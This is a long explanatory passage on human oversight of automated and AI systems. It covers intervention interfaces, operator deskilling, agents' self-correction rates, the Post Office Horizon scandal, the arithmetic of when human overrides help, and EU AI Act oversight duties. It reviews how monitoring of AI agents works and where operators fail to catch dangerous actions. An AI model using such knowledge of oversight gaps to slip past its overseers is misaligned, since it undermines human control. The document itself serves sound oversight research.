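A larger weakness of his framework, which he also acknowledges, is that nobody has an objective measure of how much control a person has, so a company can claim to have achieved both by adding a settings page. *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) calls the framework programmatic, meaning that it sets a direction without explaining the mechanism. The refund example suggests a rough measure, the share of harmful outcomes the operator could still prevent or reverse once she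 understood them.

### Intervening without shutting down

Truck drivers sometimes switch off their emergency braking assistant near motorway entrances, because a car that joins close in front of them can trigger unwanted braking. Some then forget to switch it back on. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, proposes a button that suspends the assistant for a set time and signals when it is active again.

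Herrmann uses "intervention" to mean an exceptional and temporary change that lets the system carry on afterwards. An emergency stop doesn't qualify because it ends the process. It may also require an awkward restart, so people avoid using it and find workarounds. Permanent changes to the system don't qualify either. For example, if someone asks an office coffee machine for extra water in one cup, the next person should still get the usual amount. But if nearly everyone asks for more water, someone should change the setting.

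Herrmann sorts interventions into six levels by the mental effort they require. Delaying one warehouse order until a storm has passed is easy. Entering new data for an emergency order takes more thought, and changing the rule that gives certain goods priority takes even more. The harder levels involve experiments, effects that appear only later, and several processes that influence one another. He derived these levels from a theory of how people plan their actions and did not test them.

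An intervention interface should meet several requirements:

- It gives the operator the information she needs to decide whether to intervene and what the effects might be, without relying on her memory of earlier states.
- It shows when an intervention begins and ends, and who controls what in the meantime. Everyone whom the change affects can see this.
- Its controls are as quick to reach and as easy to use as an emergency stop.
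- It lets her end the intervention quickly and undo its effects where necessary.
- It records what she did, what happened, and ideally why she did it.
- It offers a choice of interventions, some with immediate effects and others with effects later.
- It lets her address the part that is at fault, whether the system has sensed, decided or acted wrongly.

The last requirement can save a lot of work. If the museum's agent misreads faded labels, the archivist can supply better scans and leave the rest of the agent's work alone, but new scans won't help if the agent reads the labels correctly and then files them in the wrong folder.

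Herrmann adds that employees will reject a system's output only if their organisation backs them. He also says managers should set rules about who may intervene and when, because an intervention can affect colleagues who don't know about it.

His automatic return to normal suits the truck because the driver is generally safer with the braking assistant on, but it could be dangerous for an agent. If the archivist pauses the migration because it is damaging files, it should not resume after ten minutes while she is still investigating. A tool should return by itself to whichever state is safer, which is usually the paused one for an agent that deletes things.

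Herrmann found individual examples, such as the "party mode" on a heating system, but no complete intervention interface designed to meet these requirements. He also notes that interventions are difficult to test in a laboratory, because they respond to rare problems that researchers can't easily anticipate or reproduce. The requirements are sensible, but no one has shown that a tool that meets them prevents more harm than a good pause button.

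### Taking over without practice

Bainbridge wrote about chemical plants and flight decks, where designers often automated tasks because they considered human operators unreliable, then left operators the tasks they had not managed to automate. These "ironies of automation" mean that operators have to take over in the hardest cases, but are out of practice because the machine handles the easy ones.

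Operators who rarely control a process by hand lose skills and knowledge, or never develop them. An experienced plant operator brings a process smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, but one who is out of practice overshoots and then has to correct her own corrections. She also finds it harder to recall knowledge she rarely uses, and she lacks a current picture of the process, which takes time to build. Operators who controlled plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what was happening.

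Watching the machine is a poor substitute for being able to control it. Bainbridge cites studies in which even highly motivated people could keep their visual attention on a source where little happened for only about half an hour. The organisation also installed the computer because it decides faster or better than a person, so the operator can't check each decision as it happens and can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

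For the archivist, the difficult case might be a batch of records with damaged labels and contradictory dates. The agent has handled all the ordinary records for six months, so these difficult ones would be the first she has catalogued herself since the spring.

Bainbridge's paper draws on research about physical processes, so it doesn't show how quickly an archivist or a caseworker loses her skills. However, in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) looked for the ironies it describes in three areas that depend on technology and found places where they persisted.

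One response is to practise without the system. Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or a simulator where that was impractical. The archivist could catalogue 20 records a week herself and compare her work with the agent's. A simulator can't reproduce a fault that no one knows about, so training has to teach general ways of solving problems as well as responses to specific faults. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the greatest investment in training.

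The system could also hand over earlier. If an operator needs ten minutes to understand the situation, the system should call her while she still has ten minutes. Bainbridge, like Norman, worried that automatic systems would compensate for problems silently, and she wanted them to watch for unusual changes and to fail obviously. An agent could similarly hand over at the first result it can't explain, with a short account of what it has tried.

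The studies Bainbridge reviewed were mixed on whether it helps to keep the person involved throughout. In one, computer assistance made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and then also had to check the computer's. In another, manual control was better for a single task, but an autopilot improved performance in a complex cockpit simulator. Involvement helps when the operator has time for it, which a person supervising several agents may not have.

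### When the agent corrects itself

Earlier handovers are also more frequent, and some interrupt an agent that was about to solve the problem. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied how often this happens in 1,259 recorded runs of agents using websites and desktop applications. Two language models marked the errors, and three researchers checked every label.

In one run, an agent searching for a flight typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It noticed the mistake at the next step and reopened the airline's site three steps later. Duan and colleagues call this self-recovery, meaning that the agent resolves an error without outside help.

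| Model and tasks | Errors | Share that the agent resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, browser and desktop | 588 | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, browser and desktop | 343 | 66% |
| Kimi K2.5, browser and desktop | 271 | 61% |
| GPT-5, web only | 201 | 33% |

When agents did recover, they usually did so quickly. The median recovery took two steps on the browser and desktop tasks and three on the web-only tasks, although the slowest took 78 steps.

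These figures also give a rough idea of how long to wait. Of every 100 errors in the browser and desktop tasks, the agent eventually resolved about 55, at least 27 of them within two steps. That leaves 73 errors, of which it would resolve at most 28, or 38%. An error that was more likely than not to resolve itself has become one that probably won't. For the web-only tasks, the chance falls from a third to about a fifth after three steps. (Some recoveries had no clear start or end, so the calculation is approximate.)

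Agents completed 60% of tasks when they resolved every error, but only 18% when they resolved some and 21% when they resolved none. Task difficulty may explain part of the gap, since agents are more likely both to resolve their errors and to finish when a task is easy.

Duan and colleagues also built a program that predicts, when an error occurs, whether the agent will recover. Depending on the model, it identified between 59% and 75% of the errors that the agent would not resolve. An operator who relied on it would get no warning of at least a quarter of these errors. The researchers never intervened, so the study can't show whether doing so would have helped.

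For oversight, the more important limit is that they counted steps and not harm, much as Zhou and colleagues counted only time in their checking schedule. The archivist can reasonably give the agent a few steps to correct itself when it opens the wrong folder. But she should pause it if its next step is a deletion, however often it has corrected itself before.

### Control in name only

An operator may have every control in the table and still be unable to change much. She may have only 30 seconds for a case that takes ten minutes to understand, or a manager who questions her whenever she pauses the system.

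The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from debates about autonomous weapons. In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) describe it as a combination of understanding, the ability to intervene and responsibility that others can trace. If a doctor disputes a diagnosis, for example, the system must let her change it, and the change must take effect. They acknowledge that the term has no agreed definition. They also expect such control to make accountability clearer, because people could show that they had exercised it reasonably.

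An organisation can easily make an operator responsible for a system without giving her the means to control it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the result a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the operator takes the blame for a failure she had little control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of Elish's cases is Three Mile Island, where much of the blame fell on operators whose instruments had given misleading readings.

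This gives organisations a bad incentive. A person who signs off every decision can be useful to them even if she never catches an error, because they can blame her when one gets through. Her signature can also lead the people affected to think the arrangement is safer than it is.

### The Post Office and Horizon

The British Post Office's Horizon system was conventional accounting software, not AI, but it shows what can happen when people have to answer for a computer's figures. Subpostmasters, who ran local branches, used Horizon for their accounts, and the Post Office held them responsible for shortfalls the system showed. For example, the BBC reports that the Post Office wrongly prosecuted Jo Hamilton in 2006 over a £36,000 shortfall at her branch in Hampshire.

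A public inquiry led by Sir Wyn Williams published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. The report puts the number of people convicted at about 1,000, according to The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers*. Williams concluded that a number of senior people at the Post Office knew the version of Horizon in use until 2010 could make errors. He also found a real possibility that 13 suicides were connected to the system. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) describes serious illness and bankruptcy, and notes that some people had to account for only small sums.

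The subpostmasters had few ways to challenge a figure. They could recount the cash and print Horizon's reports, but the High Court found in 2019 that these reports did not let them identify the cause of a shortfall. It also found that Horizon had no function for disputing a shortfall, so they had to ring a helpline. Much of the evidence that could have cleared them was in the records of the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu.

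Horizon fits Elish's idea only in part. The subpostmasters were running their branches, not supervising an automated decision-maker, and the Post Office took many of them to court rather than just letting them take the blame. The first volume covers the human impact and redress and leaves blame for later. Even so, the people using the system were held liable while others had the information, and the same could happen to a caseworker who signs off an AI system's calculations.

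Anyone who is accountable for a figure should be able to see the entries behind it and any changes other people have made to those entries. They also need a way to mark the figure as disputed, which should suspend its consequences until someone with access to the full records has investigated.

Correcting the figure years later does not undo its consequences. The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from ‘re-traumatising’ redress system* (2026) reports that the Ministry of Justice has quashed 611 convictions under an Act passed in 2024. Claimants had received about £1.44 billion by the end of January 2026, but 2,434 people were still waiting for full redress.

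## Does the power to override improve decisions?

An operator who can replace or reject a system's output can fix its errors, but she can also spoil correct outputs. Whether decisions improve depends on how often she does each and how often the system is wrong. If Horizon had let subpostmasters reject shortfalls, many would have rejected false ones, and a few would probably have rejected real ones.

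### When overriding reduces errors

Suppose the housing office's system recommends whether to grant or refuse each application for rent support, and a caseworker can overrule it. Three numbers determine how many wrong decisions the office makes:

- *e* is the share of the system's recommendations that are wrong.
- *c* is the share of those wrong recommendations that the caseworker corrects.
- *w* is the share of correct recommendations that she spoils.

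The errors she misses make up e(1 − c) of all cases, and the errors she introduces make up (1 − e)w. Together they give

final error = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

Without her, the error would be e. The final error is lower than that only if

ce > w(1 − e)

The power to override improves decisions only if the user corrects more errors than she introduces. Correct recommendations usually far outnumber wrong ones, so she has many more chances to introduce an error than to correct one.

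Say the system is wrong 5% of the time, and the caseworker corrects 40% of its errors and spoils 3% of its correct recommendations. Among 1,000 applications, 50 recommendations are wrong. She fixes 20 of these, but she also spoils 28 or 29 of the 950 that were right. The office's error rises from 5% to 5.85%:

0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.03 = 0.0585

If 95% of a tool's recommendations are correct, a caseworker who catches 40% of the errors but wrongly changes 3% of the correct recommendations adds more mistakes than she removes. To break even, she would have to catch 57% of the errors or wrongly change no more than 2.1% of the correct recommendations.

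The same caseworker would help if the system were worse. If 20% of its recommendations were wrong, she would reduce the error rate to 14.4%. Once the system's error rate falls below about 7%, she introduces more errors than she corrects, so an upgrade can make a useful reviewer harmful even though she works exactly as before. In practice she may also get worse at catching errors, because the remaining ones are probably harder to spot.

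The office can get more from the reviewer by choosing which applications she sees. Suppose an automated check picks out 100 applications that contain 25 of the 50 errors. If she reviews only those, she fixes 10 errors and wrongly changes about 2 correct decisions, and the office's error rate falls to 4.2%. The other 25 errors go through unreviewed, so this works only if the check is good at finding doubtful cases.

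We can only tell whether overrides improve decisions if we can eventually tell which decisions were right. An appeal may show whether a decision about rent support was right, but when a bank refuses a loan, nobody finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it.

### When one mistake costs more than the other

The condition so far counts all mistakes equally. If an uncorrected system error costs M and a spoiled correct output costs S, overriding pays when

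ceM > w(1 − e)S

or, rearranged, when M/S is greater than w(1 − e)/(ce). For the caseworker and the 5% system, that ratio is 0.0285/0.02, or about 1.4. If a missed error does more than 1.4 times as much harm as a spoiled decision, she reduces the total harm even though she increases the number of mistakes. (Her salary and the applicants' waiting time would raise the threshold.)

The same reasoning can compare two interfaces. In the approval experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people who used the consent ledger approved 10 fewer of the 120 unsafe requests than people who read the chronological log, but refused two more of the 120 harmless ones. Suppose that in ordinary use only one request in 1,000 is unsafe. For every 1,000 requests, switching from the log to the ledger would then have these effects:

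unsafe approvals prevented: 1 × 10/120 ≈ 0.083

extra wrong refusals: 999 × 2/120 ≈ 16.7

16.7 / 0.083 ≈ 200

The ledger is therefore worth using only if an unsafe approval does more than about 200 times as much harm as a wrong refusal. If a wrong refusal wastes a minute, an unsafe approval would have to do more harm than the loss of about three hours' work. The threshold rises steeply as unsafe requests become rarer, from about 20 times if one request in 100 is unsafe to about 2,000 times if one in 10,000 is.

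These figures are based on the experiment's point estimates, which are uncertain. The threshold depends on a difference of two refusals, and two more would have doubled it to 400. After adjustment for differences between participants and scenarios, the ledger's effect on harmless approvals could be anything from a loss of 10.9 percentage points to a gain of 7.5. The ledger is worthwhile at any ratio if it prevents some unsafe approvals without causing extra refusals, but no ratio can justify extra refusals if it prevents no unsafe approvals. People may also behave differently when unsafe requests are this rare, and the calculation leaves out the ledger's small speed advantage over the log.

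### Recruiters and lenders with an AI adviser

In 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested how 1,411 hiring and lending professionals in Italy and Germany used an AI system's advice. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) report the results in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public as applicants. As a proxy for job performance, the applicants spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers. As a proxy for loan repayment, they received 100 units of experimental money, which grew to 300, and chose how much to give back. The researchers then trained AI models to predict which applicants would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score, and they strongly favoured men and, to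 a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality.

Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times. About a third worked alone, a third had advice from a fair model, and a third from a generic one. Those with advice saw the model's grade for each applicant and how much each characteristic contributed to it. The researchers also told them whether relying on the model might lead them to discriminate. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

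The professionals hardly followed the advice. Even when the two applicants' overall grades differed by two points, they chose the one with the better grade only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin. They followed the fair models no more than the generic ones. Most would have earned significantly more by always following either model's recommendation, and as a group they earned no more than the professionals who had no advice. They overrode more of the models' good recommendations than bad ones.

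Even so, the advice changed whom the professionals favoured. Without AI, they tended to prefer women to men. With a fair model this preference disappeared, and with a generic model they discriminated against women. Professionals without AI also favoured Germans, but the fair models did not reduce this bias, and professionals who used a generic model discriminated against Italians. These are averages over both countries, and they hide the fact that Germans said they preferred German applicants and Italians said they preferred Italians.

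People can largely ignore advice and still absorb its bias. A generic model favoured the same gender almost every time it compared a man with a woman, so its small influence on each choice added up. The professionals' own preferences also affected their choices just as much with advice as without it.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on an algorithm, rather than automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output without enough checking. This fits how rarely they followed the advice. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about operators who approve nearly everything. The professionals did not prevent the generic models' discrimination, but they presumably reduced it, because a bank that automatically applied such a model's strong preference for men would have favoured men more consistently.

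The experiment used sums and a game rather than real careers and mortgages, and participants never learned how their choices had turned out. In follow-up interviews, 13 of them said this lack of feedback made it hard to judge the AI or themselves. They saw their role as representing their employer, put its interests above their own view of fairness, and wanted better guidance on when to overrule a recommendation. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary, recommends providing such guidance and giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases.

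### Better than the person alone, worse than the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, to estimate an average effect. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), released in October 2026, covers 420 papers on generative AI and shares almost no studies with the first analysis.

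Both express the difference as Hedges' g, where a positive number means that the combination did better.

| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI, against the person alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Person with AI, against the better of the person alone and the AI alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

The second comparison means that in a typical experiment, the person and the AI together did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. On average, people still did clearly better with AI than without it.

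In the 2024 analysis, people and AI together outperformed either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

An example from Vaccaro and colleagues shows why. Researchers tested the same interface on several tasks. In two of them, identifying birds in photographs and spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time.

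| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

The system's error rate, e, was therefore 27% in both. For every 100 AI answers, people corrected 17 more than they spoiled with the birds, but spoiled 4 more than they corrected with the reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to trust their own judgement. This is plausible, particularly for the reviews, where people alone did little better than chance, but they did not test it in the meta-analysis.

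The 2024 results don't support the inference in *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) that better AI models may lead to poorer outcomes. The loss in those results is relative to a benchmark that rises as the AI improves. In the same data, people gained more from AI when it was better than they were (g = 0.74, compared with people alone). In the caseworker example, when the system's error falls from 20% to 5%, her overrides change from helping to harming, but the office's final error still falls from 14.4% to 5.85%.

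The type of task also mattered. In the 2024 analysis, human-AI combinations performed worse than the better of the two alone when people chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27). When people created something, such as a text or an image, the average effect was positive (g = 0.19) but not statistically distinguishable from zero. Most oversight consists of decisions, so the negative result is the relevant one.

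That result may partly reflect how researchers set up the tasks. In most of the decision experiments, the AI made a complete decision and then the person made it again. Only three of the 106 experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. In the 2026 analysis, results were better when the person and the AI divided the work, relative both to people alone and to whichever of the two did better alone. In the housing office, the system might calculate income while the caseworker judges whether an applicant's explanation for a missing payslip is credible. The finding is exploratory, though, and experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

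The evidence on explanations is mixed. In the 2024 analysis, neither explanations nor displayed confidence levels made a significant difference. In the 2026 analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, but it doesn't report that they helped people and AI together outperform the better of the two alone.

The newer figures are best treated as provisional. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The comparison with the better of the two uses just 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, because few experiments tested the AI alone. Still, two very different sets of studies show the same pattern.

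An organisation can't always choose the better of the person and the AI, because it may not know in advance which is better, or the law may forbid it to let the AI decide alone. It is then more useful to compare people working with the AI to people working alone. But neither this comparison nor one with the better of the two gives special weight to a rare disaster, and preventing one may be the main reason to have an operator.

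### What does the operator know?

Two earlier field studies reached opposite conclusions about discretion, and the people in them had very different information.

The first concerns a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers decide whether a call about possible abuse or neglect needs an investigation. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that summarised its records on the family as a risk score from 1 to 20. The county later discovered that a fault had made some of the data behind the scores wrong, often showing zero when the records held another value. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used this fault to study what workers did when the displayed score was wrong in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. They could recalculate the correct scores and compare them with decisions on 11,802 calls.

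The workers followed the tool's scores more closely than before, but they still resisted many of the wrong ones. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher than the one displayed, and only about 30% of the rest. The investigations suggest that the workers were right, because social workers opened a case for more than half of the underestimated families they visited, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

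Workers needed a supervisor's approval to leave a call with one of the highest scores uninvestigated. They still declined to investigate 34% of the calls that the tool flagged in this way, and 43% of those that it had flagged by mistake. The nine-point difference is modest, and workers investigated more than half of the wrongly flagged calls. Some of those calls may have deserved investigation for reasons that the score did not cover, so c and w are hard to measure outside a laboratory.

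De-Arteaga and colleagues think access to other information was crucial. The workers had heard the call, and they could open the county's records, which still held the correct family history. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and people hired later may not do as well. The tool displayed only the score, not its inputs. Displaying the inputs might have exposed the fault, or it might have persuaded workers that they didn't need to open the records.

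The second study gives a less favourable picture. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) examined 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The researchers could not name the job but compare it to data entry or call-centre work. The test was an online questionnaire that gave each applicant a green, yellow or red score, and managers could choose whether to consider it. High turnover was a serious problem for these firms, whose typical recruit left after 99 days, so the researchers used length of stay as their main measure of a good hire.

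The test helped, with workers hired after its introduction staying about 25% longer. The researchers then looked at exceptions, such as hiring someone with a yellow score while an applicant with a green one went unhired. Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, the opposite of what would be expected if they made exceptions only when they knew something useful. For some firms, the researchers could also measure output per hour, and they found no sign that managers were accepting shorter stays in exchange for faster workers.

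| | Child-welfare workers | Hiring managers |
|---|---|---|
| What the tool displayed | A risk score from 1 to 20 | A green, yellow or red score |
| What else they had | The call itself, and records with the correct data | Interviews and CVs |
| What was wrong with the tool | A fault had distorted some scores | No known fault, though its predictions were imperfect |
| Result | They overruled wrong scores more often than correct ones | Those who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner |
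| Main weakness of the evidence | The benchmark is the corrected score, and nobody knows what an investigation would have found in the other cases | The data do not include job offers |

Because the data don't include job offers, a manager who hires a yellow applicant after every green one has declined would appear to have made an exception. Hoffman and colleagues address this by comparing managers at the same location and adjusting for the mix of applicants. They don't claim that every exception was a mistake, or that firms should forbid them all. A firm might instead limit how many exceptions each manager can make.

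The welfare workers could check the score against better versions of the facts it was based on. The managers had impressions from interviews, and Hoffman and colleagues cite psychological research showing that interviewers are often overconfident about their ability to read candidates. A manager with a strong feeling about someone may have no more information than the test uses. This difference in information seems the most natural explanation for the opposite results, although the two studies differ in too many other ways to prove it.

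More recent work also suggests that people vary widely around the average. *Man and machine*, a review of AI in the courts published in March 2026, reports that judges in one study followed a pretrial risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time. It also describes a 2025 study of 62 judges, some of whom outperformed the algorithm, perhaps because they were better at picking out what mattered from the additional information. But 2024 research on sentencing found that race helped predict when judges departed from algorithmic advice. A court that gives all its judges the same discretion therefore gets both the benefit of good overrides and the harm of biased ones.

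*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a paper on college admissions, reviews other evidence, which is mixed. In a randomised trial at Georgia State University, about two-thirds of advisers' interventions with students plausibly drew on information that the algorithm lacked. In an experiment by Sele and Chugunova, people who monitored an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate, the opposite of what the welfare workers did.

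These studies all concern advice about people. The operator of an AI agent often has another kind of information, because she knows what she asked for and what she would never have wanted. The purchasing employee can recognise that her colleagues' salaries shouldn't be sent to a supplier, even if she couldn't write the email any better than the agent. But she can catch the mistake only if the tool shows her the second sheet.

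### Accepting an algorithm and improving it

An organisation might give people an override simply so that they will agree to use the system. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) asked people to make forecasts for money, using either their own judgement or an imperfect algorithm. Participants were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even when the researchers allowed only slight changes. They also performed better as a result.

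It would be easy to conclude that the changes improved the forecasts, but performance can rise without that. Suppose that the algorithm's forecasts are wrong by 10 points on average and people's own forecasts by 16. When nobody may change the algorithm, 40 of 100 people choose it. When people may adjust it slightly, 70 choose it, but their adjustments increase its average error to 11. (These numbers are invented for illustration.)

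without adjustment: 0.40 × 10 + 0.60 × 16 = 13.6

with adjustment: 0.70 × 11 + 0.30 × 16 = 12.5

The group's average error falls even though the adjustments made the algorithm's forecasts less accurate, because 30 people gave up their own, poorer forecasts. This may be worthwhile for a firm whose staff refuse to use a good tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe the finding less favourably, as evidence that people will knowingly sacrifice some accuracy to gain control.

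The power to override can improve decisions by persuading people to use an algorithm instead of their own worse forecasts, but only if they are free to refuse the algorithm. Where an office already requires caseworkers to use the system, their overrides improve decisions only if they correct more errors than they introduce. The effect also depends on how far people can change the result. Limiting adjustments to two points on a forecast caps the damage from a bad one, but there is no such cap when an override turns an approval into a refusal.

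The finding by Dietvorst and colleagues supports making systems adjustable to encourage people to use them. A company that reports high adoption, or that operators like having an override button, has shown that people accept the system. To learn whether the button improves decisions, the company would need to compare decisions made with the button available to those the system would have made alone.

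### Can oversight make a bad system look safe?

Weak oversight may do harm beyond the decisions an operator gets wrong. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that such policies can legitimise systems governments should not use. On this account, people can't reliably correct an algorithm's mistakes, but requiring them to check it creates a false sense of security. An agency can then adopt a flawed algorithm with less scrutiny and avoid responsibility for the results. Green accepts that human oversight might be a reasonable compromise if it worked.

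Several results in this section support the first part of the argument. The hiring and lending professionals did not prevent discrimination, and managers' exceptions were associated with worse hires. The best evidence against that part comes from the child-welfare study, in which workers caught many of a government algorithm's errors in real cases without being warned that it was faulty. De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that people can guard against such errors and that designers should concentrate on helping them do so.

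The reply shows that effective oversight is possible, but a law or policy that only requires a human reviewer doesn't provide the conditions that made it work in Allegheny County. An agency could comply by having an inexperienced caseworker review a score in two minutes without access to the records. Green's criticism applies fully to that arrangement.

Another reply is that removing the reviewer may be worse. If an agency is already using an algorithm, affected people would be left with the algorithm alone. That would be an improvement only if the reviewer made more decisions worse than better, or if review did more harm than good once its costs were included. Green's argument is stronger before an agency adopts a system, when it can still decide not to. At that stage, the agency should not answer evidence that the algorithm is inaccurate or unfair by saying that a person will check its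 output.

People may also want a human decision-maker for reasons other than accuracy. An applicant can explain her circumstances to a caseworker, who can recognise that the form did not cover them. This is a benefit, but the caseworker needs time to listen and the authority to act on what she hears. Without both, the applicant gains little, and the caseworker may become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a decision she could not change.

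The claim that oversight rules reduce scrutiny is harder to assess because it concerns how agencies, courts and the public behave, which none of these experiments tested. A proper test would compare how closely officials examine similar systems with and without a human reviewer. The claim is plausible, since it is easy to promise a reviewer and outsiders can rarely check that promise, but the size of any effect is unknown.

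Wilson and colleagues extend Green's criticism to companies and researchers who use the phrase "human in the loop" to make a system sound safe. They call this "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, and advise readers to ask what effect the person in the loop has and whether there is evidence for it.

An override rate would not be enough to show whether overrides improve decisions. The caseworker with the 5% system overrules nearly 5% of its recommendations, and about 59% of those overrides replace a right decision with a wrong one. In an annual report, her override rate might look like healthy independence. The office would have to publish how many of its overrides were correct and an estimate of the errors that nobody overruled.

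## What do laws and regulators require of these tools?

Green criticised policies that call for a human reviewer but nothing else. The EU's AI Act also sets requirements for the software the reviewer uses and the organisation she works for. Most of these requirements apply only to high-risk AI systems, which the Act defines mainly by their use in areas such as education, employment, credit and public benefits. Some AI in regulated products is also high-risk.

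If the housing office is in the EU, its system for recommending who gets rent support would normally count as high-risk. The purchasing employee's agent probably wouldn't, since answering a supplier's questions is not on the list of high-risk uses.

The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. None of the high-risk duties described here applies to either before December 2027.

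### Article 14, clause by clause

The European Commission's *Article 14* contains the current wording. Its first paragraph requires providers to design high-risk systems, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people can oversee them effectively while in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse.

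The fourth paragraph lists what the people in charge of oversight must be able to do. The Act names hardly any features apart from a stop button, so the right-hand column below shows one way to turn these requirements into features for the housing office.

| Clause | What the operator must be able to do | What an inspector could look for |
|---|---|---|
| 4(a) | Understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults | A list of the kinds of application it handles badly, with error rates; a warning when a data source fails |
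| 4(b) | Remain aware of automation bias | A screen that asks for the caseworker's own view before it shows the recommendation; regular reports to her on errors she missed |
| 4(c) | Interpret the output correctly | The facts behind each recommendation, linked to their sources; a plain statement of what a score means |
| 4(d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A "reject" button as easy to reach as "accept"; a way to decide a case without the system; a way to correct a decision after the letter has gone out |
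| 4(e) | Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | A stop control that works when the inspector tries it; a list of the applications it left unfinished |

Clause 4(d) covers both overriding and reversing a recommendation, which need separate controls. A caseworker overrides a recommendation when she rejects it before anyone acts on it. Reversing it may require her to restart a payment and write to the applicant again, so the tool has to connect to the systems that carry out the decision. If she can change the recommendation on her screen but the payment system keeps the old one, she has not overridden it.

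An inspector who only checks that each feature exists could easily approve a bad tool. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes an experiment with 220 clinicians. The clinicians chose treatments less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a limited explanation that was easy to understand. Such an explanation would probably satisfy an inspector checking the tool against clause 4(c).

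The article also sets no standard for how many errors operators should catch. In Anthropic's test, people stopped fewer than one in seven dangerous commands, although each person had a working button to refuse them. Because the first paragraph requires *effective* oversight, the better reading is that an inspector should ask for evidence of how operators perform. A provider could still argue that it had enabled oversight and that the operators had failed to use it. The abilities in the fourth paragraph also apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves plenty of room for dispute.

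Under the third paragraph, providers can build some measures into the software and identify others for the deployer to carry out, such as having a second caseworker check each refusal. The measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

The fifth paragraph is much more specific about remote biometric identification, such as picking a person out of a crowd by her face. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can lift this rule where they consider it disproportionate for police, migration, border control and asylum, which are some of the uses in which a false match could do the most harm.

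### Instructions, logs, staff and explanations

Beyond the interface, the Act covers logs (Article 12), instructions (Article 13), deployers (Article 26) and explanations to affected people (Article 86).

The provider must state in its instructions how accurate the system is, by which metric, and what might reduce that accuracy. It must also describe the oversight measures and, where appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups. Suppose the housing office reads that 95% of recommendations are right overall but only 80% for self-employed applicants. It can then send those applicants to its most experienced caseworkers, which is likely to help more than a general warning that the system can make mistakes.

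High-risk systems must also record events automatically, so that people can trace how the system worked, spot risks and monitor it. Article 12 requires the log to identify the people who verified a result only if the system is used for remote biometric identification. The housing office's log might therefore record the recommendation and its time, but not whether the caseworker opened the payslips before she agreed. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and errors miss breakdowns in how people share work with a system and oversee it. This seems right for the housing office, where nobody could use such a log to tell a careful caseworker from one who accepts everything unread.

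Deployers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise. Six months is short for a disputed decision. In the Horizon case, 13 years passed between Jo Hamilton's prosecution and the High Court's findings. An office that deletes its logs as soon as the law allows may have nothing to examine when an applicant learns that something went wrong.

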